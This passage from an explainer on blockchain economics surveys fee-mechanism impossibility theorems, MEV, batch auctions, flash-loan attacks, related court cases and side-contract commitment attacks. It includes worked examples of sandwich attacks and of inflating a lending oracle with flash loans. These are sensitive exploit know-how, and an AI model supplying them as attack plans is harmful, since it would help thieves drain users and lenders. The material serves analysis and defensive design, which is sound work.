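Chung and Shi's theorem left Roughgarden's original question open, because off-chain-agreement-proofness is a weaker requirement than the one in their theorem. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, illustrate the difference with a third-price auction for a single place. In their example, with values multiplied by eight, three users value the place at 8, 4 and 2. The first user wins and pays the producer 2, for a joint gain of 8 that no deal can improve on. But if the second user bids 16 instead of 4, he wins and pays 2, and he and the producer together gain 4 instead of 2.

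Gafni and Yaish then work out which deterministic mechanisms remain when a block has a place for only one transaction. To prevent off-chain deals, the mechanism has to give the place to the highest bidder and burn a fixed amount $r$, or leave the place empty if nobody bids at least $r$. Suppose $r$ is 2 and the bids are 10 and 7. To make truthful bidding dominant, the winner has to pay 7, of which the producer keeps 5. If 10 is the only bid, the winner should pay 2, all of it burned, but the producer could add a fake bid of 7 to raise the price and keep 5. To prevent this, the price would have to depend only on the winner's own bid, and truthful bidding would no longer be dominant. Only the trivial mechanism, which never sells the place, satisfies all three requirements.

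In a randomised mechanism, a fake bid sometimes wins, which costs the producer money. Gafni and Yaish couldn't rule out every randomised mechanism, but they proved that any that met all three requirements would achieve at most 0.842 of the best possible joint gain in the worst case. Chung and colleagues, working independently at the same time, closed most of this gap by proving that no useful truthful mechanism, randomised or not, meets Roughgarden's requirements when block space is limited, so the 0.842 bound covers no useful mechanisms.

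### Ways round the theorems

That last theorem covers only truthful mechanisms. Roughgarden's definition allows one bidding rule to show that users have a dominant strategy and a different one to show that deals are unprofitable. Chung and colleagues use this to construct a non-truthful mechanism that formally satisfies all three requirements, though they call it contrived. They propose a stricter definition, global side-contract-proofness, in which honest bidding itself has to maximise the joint gain. Under that definition, the impossibility covers non-truthful mechanisms too.

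Another option is to settle for a Bayesian equilibrium among users. In earlier work, Gafni and Yaish found such a mechanism that also keeps the producer honest and prevents off-chain deals, if users' values are drawn independently from one known distribution. It is essentially a first-price auction in which a program shades the bids, like the program that halved Ana's report in the first section. On a blockchain, however, somebody has to know the distribution, which changes whenever demand does.

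Chung and Shi instead question the assumption that fake bids are free. On Bitcoin, nobody can reliably withdraw a transaction after sending it, so a fake bid left out of this block may enter a later one and pay the fee to a different producer. Their model therefore subtracts from a cheater's payoff a fraction $\gamma$ of the worst possible loss, which is the difference between the bid and the transaction's true value. In this model, their burning second-price auction satisfies user and producer incentive compatibility and side-contract-proofness for any $\gamma$ above zero.

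In the simplest case, $\gamma$ is 1 and the producer colludes with at most one user. Suppose the block holds four transactions, of which two go through and two only help to set prices. Ana, Ben, Carla and a fourth user bid 10, 8, 3 and 2. Ana and Ben get through and pay 3 each. The producer receives the sum of the two lower bids, 5, and the protocol burns the remaining 1. If the producer adds a fake bid of 7, it receives 7 + 3 = 10 and gains 5, but it may later have to pay 7. If Carla instead raises her bid to 7.99 to benefit the producer, the producer gains 4.99 and Carla risks losing the same amount.

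The general version is much more wasteful. It picks transactions at random from the top $k$ bids and confirms only $\gamma k/c$ of them, rounded down, where $c$ is the number of users the producer may collude with. If $\gamma$ is one half and $c$ is two, a block with eight candidates and two price-setters confirms two transactions. Chung and Shi prove that randomness is necessary here. Even if cheaters bear the worst possible loss, no deterministic mechanism that ever confirms two bids can be both incentive compatible for users and side-contract-proof against the producer and two users. Gafni and Yaish note that good randomness is hard to get on a blockchain, and that Ethereum's source is known to be manipulable. Chung and Shi also warn that a sender on Ethereum might be able to make a transaction expire after a given block, which would make fake bids free again.

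Ganesh and colleagues use a cryptographic protocol to run a second-price auction in which the producer decides which bids to forward without seeing the amounts. The producer would still want to add a fake bid as a reserve price, so this design fails the standard requirement for producers. They suggest letting the producer set the reserve openly instead. If users' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, it chooses 5, and truthful bidding remains best for users. The producer then has no reason to demand a private entry fee, since the reserve already earns it as much as possible.

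But this auction doesn't prevent collusion. If Carla values an empty place at 4, she and the producer would both gain from a deal to let her in for 3. Ganesh and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited space, no mechanism that is simple for both users and producers can resist both off-chain threats and collusion in the strong sense. EIP-1559 resists collusion when there is enough room, and the sealed auction resists threats.

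All of these theorems assume that the colluders trust each other. *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick, 2024) drops this assumption and requires the deal to be incentive compatible. Suppose the protocol sets a price of 10, which the producer keeps, and a user values a place in the block at 5. The producer can offer a refund of 6, so that it earns 4 and the user gains 1. But a user who values the place at 20 can claim to value it at 5 and get the same refund. This user then gains 16 instead of 10, and the producer earns 4 instead of 10.

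The producer can avoid this by refunding 5 to everyone who values the place at 5 or more, which is equivalent to cutting the price to 5. Whether this is profitable depends on how much users value the place. If a user's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20, a price of 10 earns the producer 5 on average and a price of 5 earns it only 3.75, so it won't offer the refund. A price of 15 also earns 3.75, and both sides would gain by agreeing to lower it to 10. In this example, the producer and users can gain by colluding exactly when the posted price is above 10. The producer can keep the users' payments, which the earlier theorems ruled out.

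Ferreira and colleagues prove this only for a single user and a single place. They also say that the older definitions are still right for a producer that sends its own transactions, since that producer doesn't have to worry about being lied to.

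## Exchange contracts: the order of trades and the prices other contracts read

An ordinary payment only has to get into a block, but the result of a trade on an exchange contract also depends on the trades before it in that block, because each trade changes the price of the next one.

Most of these contracts are automated market makers, and Uniswap is the best-known example. An automated market maker holds a stock of two tokens, called a pool, and trades with anyone at a price that follows from a formula. Under the widely used constant-product rule, the two stocks multiplied together must give the same number after a trade as before it. If the pool holds $x_0$ ETH (ether) and $y_0$ USDC, a trader who pays in $y$ USDC receives $x$ ETH, where

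$$(x_0 - x)(y_0 + y) = x_0\,y_0.$$

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. For a very small trade, the price of one ETH is the ratio of the two balances, 2,000 USDC. Ana then pays in 100,000 USDC. The pool now has 2,100,000 USDC and must keep about 952.4 ETH, so she gets 47.6 ETH at an average price of 2,100. The next small buyer would pay 2,205. The formula contains no information about the wider market. The pool's price stays close to the market price only because other traders profit from correcting it, for example by buying ETH elsewhere at 2,000 and selling it to the pool.

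### A sandwich attack

Suppose an attacker sees Ana's order before it is in a block, buys ETH just before her order executes, and sells it just after. The example ignores the pool's trading fee.

| Trade | Trader receives | ETH left in pool | USDC left in pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker buys with 100,000 USDC | 47.6 ETH | 952.4 | 2,100,000 |
| Ana buys with 100,000 USDC | 43.3 ETH | 909.1 | 2,200,000 |
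| Attacker sells 47.6 ETH | 109,502 USDC | 956.7 | 2,090,498 |

The attacker makes about 9,500 USDC and holds no ETH at the end. Ana gets 4.3 ETH less than she would have without the attack. That ETH stays in the pool, and the attacker takes out roughly its value in USDC. A 0.3% trading fee would cost the attacker only about 600 USDC over the two trades.

Ana's main protection is to state the least ETH she will accept, and the contract cancels her trade if it would give her less. But the attacker can read this minimum too, and can push the price exactly that far. If Ana ends up with $u$ ETH, the attacker's profit is

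$$2{,}100{,}000 - \frac{2{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000 - u}.$$

| Ana's minimum (ETH) | Attacker's first purchase (USDC) | Attacker's profit (USDC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 47 | 13,400 | 1,360 |
| 45 | 58,800 | 5,760 |
| 43.3 | 100,000 | 9,500 |
| 40 | 186,600 | 16,670 |

A strict minimum keeps the loss small. But with a minimum of 47 ETH, Ana's trade also fails whenever honest buyers spend more than about 13,400 USDC ahead of her, and she still pays for gas.

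### Producers who care what is in the block

Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit a block producer can make by including, leaving out or reordering transactions. Anyone can attempt a sandwich, but an outsider has to pay to get two transactions into the right places, while the producer can put them there directly. A producer who can make 9,500 USDC by ordering three trades has little reason to care about the tips on them.

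The fee mechanisms in the previous section assumed a producer who counts only fees. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers*, give the producer a private value $v_{BP}(B)$ for the block $B$ as well, so that it maximises

$$v_{BP}(B) + \text{net fees earned}.$$

The value can come from a sandwich, a loan ready for liquidation or a bet with a friend. The paper proves that a mechanism that ever charges users cannot both give them all a dominant bidding strategy and be incentive compatible for a producer who can earn this value.

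EIP-1559 fails this test even when the block has plenty of room. Suppose the base fee is 5, Ana values a place at 10, and the producer can make 6 by trading immediately after her. The producer gains by including her even if she bids nothing and it pays the base fee itself, so her best bid is zero. If the opportunity were worth only 4, she would have to bid 1 to be included. Her best bid therefore depends on the value of the opportunity, which only the producer knows. (Ethereum rejects bids below the base fee, so in practice the producer would have to refund her privately.) Bahrani and colleagues show that the damage to users' incentives under EIP-1559 scales exactly with the value that the producer can extract from their transactions.

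Charging no fees avoids this conflict, but the producer then has reason to choose the trades it can profit from most, even if users value other trades more. If Ana values the last place at 1,000 and Dan values it at 1, but the producer can make 10 from Dan's trade, Dan gets the place. Mechanisms without fees can't guarantee any meaningful share of the total value that a block could provide, according to a second theorem.

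Both theorems apply to mechanisms that use only bids. Bahrani and colleagues see them as a reason to add other components, such as competition between producers, trusted hardware or cryptography. Designers can also change an exchange contract's rules so that the order of trades matters less.

### One price for every trade in a batch

If the contract collects all the trades in a block and settles them at a single price, their order makes no difference. The attacker would buy and sell at the same price and earn nothing.

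Traders may still gain by lying about what they want, though. Suppose Ana and Ben each value one ETH at 2,205 USDC and have plenty of money. The contract sells them equal amounts until the pool's price reaches 2,205, and charges both the average price of 2,100. Each gets 23.8 ETH and gains 2,500 USDC. If Ana claims a value of 2,250, the contract sells her another 9.6 ETH. The pool releases this ETH at prices above 2,205, which is more than it is worth to her. But both traders still pay the average price, which rises to 2,121, so Ben covers part of the extra cost. Ana's gain rises to about 2,790 USDC and Ben's falls to about 1,990.

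*Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict as general. It cites a 2026 proof that a batch mechanism can have any two of incentive compatibility, a uniform price and weak local efficiency, but not all three. Weak local efficiency means that nobody who was willing to trade at the pool's opening price would still gain by trading further with the pool in the same direction.

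### Rules about the order

A network can instead let prices vary within the block but restrict the order of trades. For example, it could require a sale to come next whenever the price is above its level at the start of the block and both purchases and sales are waiting. Anyone can check a finished block against this rule. In the sandwich above, the attacker's sale would have to come directly after their purchase, so the attacker would break even and Ana would get her 47.6 ETH.

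The attacker could still hold the ETH and sell it in the next block. That is riskier, because another trader may sell first or the market price may fall in the 12 seconds between blocks. A producer could also leave out Ana's trade without breaking the rule.

First come, first served is harder to verify because computers in different places receive transactions in different orders. If three computers see the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A, so a majority vote produces a cycle and can't settle which transaction came first. Zhang and colleagues note that a user can create such cycles deliberately. Ordering by arrival time also favours whoever has the fastest connection.

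### Market makers that reward truthful bids

Chan, Wu and Shi treated the market maker as a mechanism for a whole batch of bids. Each bid states a direction, a budget and the value the trader puts on each unit. The contract sets what each trader pays and receives. It gets no outside subsidy, and the pool must end up back on its pricing curve.

The aim is to stop traders and the block builder from gaining by misreporting, adding false-name bids or reordering the batch. If truthful bidding is always best, someone whose honest bid would earn nothing can't profit by inserting other orders either, including orders that sandwich another person's trade.

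Chan, Wu and Shi's mechanism achieves this together with weak local efficiency, but only if the network gives every bid a trustworthy arrival time. It can also miss swaps that would benefit both traders. Ideally, the outcome would be Pareto optimal, meaning no further trade could make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Zhang and colleagues report that no mechanism can combine this with the incentive guarantee, even with trusted arrival times and even if each trader has only one account.

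Their own mechanism gets close by modifying an auction called adaptive clinching, which Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan published in 2008 for bidders with limited budgets. Suppose 10 units are for sale and the price rises steadily. Ana has 60 to spend and values each unit at 20, while Ben has 40 and values each unit at 5. At a price of 4, Ben can afford all 10 units. As the price rises further, Ana "clinches" whatever he can no longer afford, buying it at the current price. By the time the price reaches 5, Ben can afford only 8 units and Ana has clinched 2 for about 8.90. Ben then drops out, and she clinches the other 8 at 5 each. As in a second-price auction, Ana's price depends on her rival's bid, so she can't lower it by understating her value.

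Zhang and colleagues prove that Ana never gains by splitting her 60 among several accounts that appear to compete with each other, provided that the accounts' budgets add up to no more than her real one. A contract can enforce that condition by holding the money before the auction begins. The amount a pool will sell depends on the price, so to apply the method to a pool, they replace the fixed supply with a target that changes as the auction proceeds.

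The resulting market maker makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy without any need for arrival times. It has two limitations:

- Traders must not be able to overstate their budgets. If they can, no deterministic mechanism achieves the same result.
- The efficiency guarantee is weaker than full Pareto optimality. It covers only bids that were acceptable at the opening price, and it ignores gains that a trader could make by trading back with the pool in the opposite direction.

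Zhang and colleagues describe another 2026 design, which achieves full Pareto optimality by letting the pool release more tokens than the traders receive. The surplus can subsidise fees or go to the people who supplied the pool's tokens. This is similar to burning the base fee in EIP-1559, because in both cases money leaves the group that might collude over it.

All of these guarantees depend on the builder being required to include every bid. If the builder can leave some out, no market maker of this type, however inefficient, can protect traders' incentives. Ethereum's developers have committed to making such omissions harder.

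### An auction for building the block

Ethereum already has a market for extractable value. Searchers look for profitable opportunities and send builders bundles of transactions, each with a bid. Builders assemble blocks and compete through MEV-Boost to have the proposer choose theirs.

A searcher with a very profitable bundle can gain by sending it to only one builder. That builder then wins the block, and the two share the extra profit. The trading service Banana Gun has such an arrangement with the builder Titan. When a builder loses, the winning block leaves out the transactions that only that builder received, even if they were compatible with everything in the block. Zhang and colleagues cite a measurement showing that two builders produce more than 85% of Ethereum's blocks.

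*Boost+* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction that removes much of the reason for exclusive deals. Searchers send their transactions to a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that runs a program without letting its owner inspect or change it. Builders submit algorithms instead of finished blocks, and every algorithm works with the same transactions. A public baseline algorithm also builds a block. The block with the highest total payment wins, and a winning builder receives the difference between its block's payment and the second-highest. For example, if the best two blocks pay 12 and 11, the winning builder receives 1. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for builders.

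As under VCG, searchers pay for the loss they cause others. A transaction is conflict-free if it touches no data used by any other, and its searcher gets the whole bid refunded. For these transactions, truthful bidding is dominant whichever block wins, and a searcher can't gain by teaming up with a builder. For transactions that conflict, such as two attempts to exploit the same price gap, the guarantee holds only when the baseline algorithm builds a more valuable block than any builder does. In tests on historical data, it did so in 53.2% of cases. The guarantee is therefore weakest where searchers compete for the same profit and have the most reason to misreport.

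*Boost+* makes it harder to sandwich orders that users submit privately, since a builder's algorithm runs in isolation and can't pass them on. It doesn't hide orders that are already public, and the baseline algorithm includes a shortcut for choosing between competing sandwich attacks.

The design also assumes that the proposer accepts the finished block. A criminal case shows what can happen when a proposer doesn't. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutors accuse the brothers James and Anton Peraire-Bueno of taking $25 million from three traders whose bots tried to front-run other people's orders. The brothers ran validators, and when one was due to propose a block, they sent out a transaction that lured the bots into buying illiquid tokens. They then used an invalid signature to make MEV-Boost reveal the block early, and replaced their own purchase with a sale, which left the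 bots with tokens they couldn't sell. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025.

### Borrowing against a price that one trader can move

A pool's price also affects people who never trade there, because lending contracts may use it to value collateral. In the YieldBlox theft, one trade in a market with little activity made a token look almost a hundred times more valuable than it was.

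Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 units of a little-known token and 2,000,000 USDC, so the price is 2 USDC. A lending contract reads this price and lends up to 75% of the value of any tokens deposited. An attacker buys 500,000 tokens from the pool for 2,000,000 USDC, which pushes the price to 8 USDC. The lending contract now values those tokens at 4,000,000 USDC and lends 3,000,000 USDC against them. The attacker never repays the loan and is 1,000,000 USDC ahead.

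In general, let $y$ be the USDC in the pool, $m$ the factor by which the price rises and $\ell$ the share of the collateral's value that the contract lends. An attacker who deposits every token bought spends $y(\sqrt m - 1)$, can borrow $\ell\sqrt m$ times that amount, and makes

$$y\,(\sqrt{m}-1)(\ell\sqrt{m}-1).$$

| Price pushed from 2 to | Spent (USDC) | Borrowed (USDC) | Profit (USDC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
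| 3 | 449,000 | 413,000 | −37,000 |
| 4 | 828,000 | 879,000 | 50,000 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 18 | 4,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

This version of the attack is profitable when $m$ exceeds $1/\ell^2$, which is about 1.78 here. An attacker who deposits only some of the tokens, borrows, and sells the rest back to the pool can profit at any $m$ above $1/\ell$, or about 1.33. If the contract lent only half of the collateral's value, the attacker would have to more than double the price, but could still profit. A cap on total lending limits the loss but doesn't remove the incentive to attack. With a cap of 600,000 USDC on loans against this token, an attacker who has pushed the price to 8 can deposit 100,000 of the 500,000 tokens, borrow 600,000 USDC, sell the other 400,000 tokens back for about 1,778,000 USDC, and make a profit of about 378,000 USDC. Someone who already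 owns a lot of the token can borrow more after the same push, because the higher price also applies to their existing holdings.

The attacker doesn't need to own 2,000,000 USDC, because a flash loan provides money without collateral on condition that the borrower repays it within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender takes no risk. In one transaction, the attacker can take a flash loan, push up the price, borrow 3,000,000, repay the 2,000,000 and keep the rest. If any part fails, the attacker loses only the transaction fee.

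Flash loans also have ordinary uses. The Bank of Canada paper *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* (2025) puts total flash lending in 2024 at over US$2 trillion. Hacking Distributed's *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) analysed two attacks from February 2020 with returns above 500,000%. One made about $350,000 and could have made $829,500 with better-chosen amounts.

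### Averaging the price

A lending contract can use the average price over a period such as the last 30 minutes. Manipulating the price within a single transaction then fails, because a price that lasts for no time doesn't affect the average. The attacker has to keep the price high from one block to the next, and can't use a flash loan to do so because flash loans must be repaid within one transaction.

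Thirty minutes is 150 Ethereum blocks. To quadruple the average with a one-block spike, the attacker would have to raise the price 451-fold, which takes about 40 million USDC in the example pool. Other traders would then sell tokens into the pool at the inflated price, and the attacker would lose most of that money. Holding the price at four times its normal level is no cheaper, because the attacker loses about 1,000,000 USDC each time other traders push it back down. If the contract uses a geometric mean, a one-block spike would have to raise the price by a factor of $4^{150}$, which is infeasible.

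This protection is weaker against block producers. Someone who produces two blocks in a row can push the price up at the end of the first and reverse the trade at the start of the second, before anyone else can respond. With an ordinary average, this producer still needs the 40 million but gets nearly all of it back.

Averages also lag behind real price changes. Suppose the token suddenly falls from 2 to 1.20. Five minutes later, the 30-minute average is still 1.87, and the contract will lend 1.40 against a token worth 1.20. Anyone can then profit without manipulating the price, by buying tokens, borrowing against them and not repaying the loan. A longer average makes manipulation more expensive but keeps this opportunity open for longer.

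### Mango Markets

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from the lending and trading service Mango Markets. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to raise the price of Mango's token, then borrowed against contracts whose value depended on that price. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy".

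A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. In 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. The acquittal depended on whether Eisenberg had told Mango anything false. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that Mango had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay a loan or keep enough collateral. The program itself measured the collateral's value, so in the judge's view Eisenberg hadn't misrepresented that value by pressing a button marked "borrow".

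Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. They argued that "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide included instructions for borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum health level. They also pointed out that people could change or pause the program, and did so after the attack.

James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer cited the acquittal when the brothers asked the court in early 2026 to dismiss the charges against them. The judge asked whether the slashing penalty for their invalid signature operated like a rule. The lawyer called it merely a "disincentive", DL News reports. If courts accept this view, a deposit makes misconduct expensive but does not forbid it, and designers who also want legal protection would have to write down what participants may not do.

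### From false prices to faulty code

In a study for the *Journal of Financial Crime*, Hall and Stieger counted 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* that thieves stole $1.211 billion in these attacks, about 18% of the $6.568 billion stolen from decentralised finance in that period. Attacks on a contract's logic, rather than its source of prices, accounted for 28% of flash-loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% afterwards.

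Better price sources may explain part of this shift, but a few very large thefts strongly affect the percentages. The largest took $197 million, about a sixth of the total for all 72 attacks, and an attack on a voting system took $181 million. Price manipulation still accounted for a large share of losses in the later period. The count leaves out attackers who used their own money, as Eisenberg did, so it understates how much false prices have cost lenders.

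## Side contracts: bribes and binding threats between participants

In the first section, Ben couldn't credibly threaten to refuse any price above 3 for an item he values at 7. On a blockchain, he can put his money into a program that pays for the item only if the price is 3 or less. He can no longer give in, so the seller does best to ask 3 instead of just under 7. The rules of the sale and the two values are the same as before.

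Most analyses of smart contracts list the moves the contract offers and assume that players can't bind themselves to anything else. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) call this studying a game "in vitro". In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, they ask which equilibria survive on a blockchain, where players can deploy their own contracts.

### A contract as a cut in the game tree

A game tree is a diagram of every way a game can go. Each branching point belongs to the player who moves there, and each ending lists every player's payoff. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a side contract as a cut in this tree, which removes some of its owner's later moves. The cut must leave the owner at least one move at each of their turns, and must remove the same moves at points the owner can't tell apart. The details of the contract's code don't matter,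 because the other players care only about what the owner can still do. To find the equilibrium, one adds an opening move in which the owner picks a cut, then works backwards through the enlarged tree.

Suppose Ben has a coin, which he can keep or give to Ana. Ana can then trigger nuclear annihilation, the worst outcome for both of them. Without contracts, Ben keeps the coin because Ana would never carry out a threat of annihilation. But if Ana can deploy a contract before Ben chooses, she can make annihilation her only possible move if he keeps the coin, so Ben gives it to her. This outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled a dominant firm that commits itself before its rival responds.

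If both players have contracts, the first contract can depend on the second. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that this gives a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a response for each thing the follower might do. If Ben is the leader, he can bind himself to keep the coin whatever contract Ana deploys. An annihilation contract would then only get her killed, so she doesn't deploy one. Going first is never a disadvantage, because the leader can always deploy an empty contract. In practice, the leader's contract has to read the follower's, and no program can work out what every other program will do. But Landis and Schwartzbach point out that the leader's contract only has to check whether the follower deployed exactly the code it required.

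Working backwards through an ordinary tree takes time proportional to its size. A side contract can make the tree exponentially larger, because it adds a branch for every possible cut. With at most two contracts and no hidden moves, algorithms can avoid building the larger tree, and their running time grows only with the number of points in the original tree times the number of endings. If some moves are hidden, even one contract makes the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. More contracts make the problem harder still, and with an unlimited number it is intractable even when every move is public. These results concern the worst case, and small games can still be easy to check.

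### Two escrow contracts under threat

A game is Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can first deploy, in any order, binding contracts that react to one another. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game that is resilient when every player has a contract is also resilient when only some players do. They test the two escrow designs from the second section for this property.

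The first is the simplified dual-deposit contract for selling a file, which checks the file's hash whenever the buyer complains. Suppose the price is 100, the file is worth 130 to the buyer, and each side deposits 20.

| Seller sends | Buyer's response | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right file | accepts | 100 | 30 |
| Right file | disputes | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong file | disputes | −20 | 0 |
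| Wrong file | accepts | 100 | −100 |

Without side contracts, the seller sends the right file and the buyer accepts it. With them, the seller can deploy a contract that will send a wrong file unless the buyer deploys one that forces her to dispute the right file. The buyer obeys because she still gains 10 after losing her deposit, whereas if she refused, she would get her money back and gain nothing. She is vulnerable because she can bind herself; if only the seller could deploy a contract, the buyer would accept the file once she had it.

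However, the seller gets 100 whether the buyer accepts or disputes. The attack changes the equilibrium only under Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that players are "weakly malicious", meaning that they choose the outcome that is worse for others when their own gain is the same. A seller who doesn't care about the buyer's loss has no reason to attack, and even a one-cent fee for deploying the side contract would make him lose money. If the escrow paid the forfeited deposit to the seller, he would gain 20 from the false dispute, so a designer should destroy such deposits or send them elsewhere.

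In this version the threat works only if the deposit is less than 30, the buyer's gain from the trade. The full contract also lets the seller send an undecipherable string, and Landis and Schwartzbach say that the threat then works for a deposit of any size. This is true if the buyer has to complain about the string and lose both the price and her deposit. If she can accept it and lose only the price of 100, she obeys the threat only when the deposit is below 130.

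The second design, Schwartzbach's escrow with an arbiter, passes the test. Take the camera sale again, with a price of 100, wagers of 100 and an arbiter who errs 10% of the time. Ben gains nothing from a false dispute, which would cost him 20 on average because the arbiter might side with Ana. He would rather keep the camera and have Ana accept the empty delivery, but he can't force her to. Accepting would cost her 100, while his worst threat, to ship nothing and fight the dispute, would cost her only 20 on average. Ana would like to receive the camera, dispute delivery and have Ben forfeit, but she can't force this either, because he can always avoid a loss by not shipping.

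The test for Stackelberg resilience covers only the moves in the game tree, which don't include extra payments. Ben could bind himself to ship only if Ana pays another 29 into a separate contract. She would then gain 1 by paying and nothing by taking her money back. A buyer using a Stackelberg-resilient escrow can therefore still face a demand for more money.

### Bidders who replace an auction with a lottery

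A side contract can also organise bidders against the seller. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how this works in an auction of several identical items, such as places in a block. Suppose there are two places. Ana values one at 10, Ben at 8 and Carla at 6, and all three know these values. In a first-price auction, Ana and Ben each bid just over 6 to keep Carla out. The block producer earns about 12, Ana gains about 4 and Ben about 2.

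Now suppose Ana deploys the first contract. It bids 0.02 if Ben and Carla both deploy contracts that bid 0.01, and otherwise it bids just over 6, as she would have done anyway. If Ben and Carla agree, Ana gets a place for 0.02, and they tie for the other, which the producer awards at random. Ben would gain 2 in the ordinary auction, but an even chance of a place worth 8 to him is worth 4 on average, so he agrees. Carla agrees as well, because she would gain nothing in the ordinary auction and gains 3 on average in the lottery. The producer's revenue falls from about 12 to 0.03.

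With these values, any of the three can lead the attack. If Carla leads, she uses her contract to threaten a bid of just over 8, which is more than a place is worth to her. The contract makes the threat binding, even though she would never choose to carry it out herself.

| Leader | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Carla's gain | Producer's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary auction) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
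| Ana | 10 | 4 | 3 | about 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 8 | 3 | about 0 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 6 | about 0 |

The same attack works on a second-price auction, even though truthful bidding is a dominant strategy there, because Ana's contract changes the other bids as well as her own.

The attack fails if the values are too far apart. If Carla's value were 3, Ben would gain 5 in the ordinary auction and 4 in the lottery, so he would refuse Ana's offer. In general, let there be $n$ bidders with values $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_n$ and $m$ items. The leader can promise free items to some of the highest bidders to win them over. Suppose that $k$ bidders, including the leader, get an item for certain. Any other bidder with value $v$ then compares a chance of $(m-k)/(n-k)$ of a free item with paying $v_{n-m}$, the highest losing value. The bidder prefers the lottery if

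$$v\,\frac{m-k}{n-k} > v - v_{n-m}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{v}{v_{n-m}} < \frac{n-k}{n-m}.$$

The attack works if this holds for the highest value that might be left in the lottery, $v_{n-k+1}$. In the example, the ratio of values is 10/6, or about 1.67, and the limit is 2. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that when there are many bidders and their values are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the condition almost always holds if there are at most 53% more bidders than items. For Pareto distributions, which have heavier tails, the corresponding limit depends on the tail and is always below 69%.

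They also apply the attack to EIP-1559, but the base fee partly protects the producer and the protocol. If the base fee is 4, the lottery can save bidders only the tips, which would have been just over 2 each. If Ben leads, Ana gains 4 in the ordinary auction but only 3 on average in the lottery, so she refuses. (The published condition subtracts the base fee from the higher value but not from $v_{n-m}$, so it wrongly implies that she would agree.) When the base fee is high enough for everyone still interested to fit into the block, bidders don't have to compete for space, so they have no reason to join the lottery.

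Off-chain-agreement-proofness, which EIP-1559 satisfies, doesn't rule this attack out, because it only excludes deals that raise the joint gain of the producer and the users. When Ana leads, that gain falls from 18 to 17, since Carla sometimes gets a place that Ben values more. The bidders gain at the expense of the producer, who isn't a party to the deal.

Several of the attack's assumptions look doubtful on a real blockchain:

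- Everyone must know everyone else's value. Landis and Schwartzbach argue that bidders can estimate these values well when there are many bidders and the distribution is known. Bidders must also not mind risk. A risk-averse Ben might prefer a certain gain of 2 to an even chance of 8.
- The list of bidders must be fixed. Carla could obey from one account and bid 0.03 from another, and Ana's contract couldn't tell that both belonged to her. If Ben did the same, the auction would start again.
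- The producer must stay passive. A producer who sees two places about to sell for 0.03 can refuse any tip below 1, or leave Ana's contract out of earlier blocks.
- Deploying the contracts must cost almost nothing compared with the item. On Ethereum, deploying even a simple contract that holds a payment took 362,000 gas in one measurement, about 17 times as much as a plain transfer. Someone who wants a single place would spend far more on the contract than on the tip. An exchange that submits thousands of transactions could spread the cost.

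### Paying block producers to ignore a payment

Bribing a block producer to leave out somebody else's transaction requires much less coordination, and many payments depend on getting into a block before a deadline. The standard example is the hashed time-locked contract, or HTLC. Suppose Ben locks a payment for Ana in an HTLC with the hash of a secret number. Ana can claim the money by publishing the secret, and Ben can take it back if she hasn't claimed it by the deadline.

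People use HTLCs to swap currencies between two blockchains. Ana picks a secret and locks bitcoin for Ben under its hash. Ben then locks ether for Ana under the same hash, with an earlier deadline. To claim the ether, Ana must reveal the secret, which Ben then uses to claim the bitcoin. The Lightning network, which handles Bitcoin payments mostly outside the ledger, also uses HTLCs.

Now suppose Ana publishes her secret in time, but Ben wants to keep the money. He prepares a refund transaction with a large fee, which becomes valid only at the deadline. A producer who includes Ana's claim now earns her fee $f_A$ instead of the ordinary fee $f$, but loses any chance of collecting Ben's fee $f_B$. A producer who makes a share $s$ of all blocks has a chance $s$ of making the block in which Ben's refund can go through. Ignoring Ana is therefore more profitable for every producer if

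$$f_B > \frac{f_A - f}{s_{\min}} + f,$$

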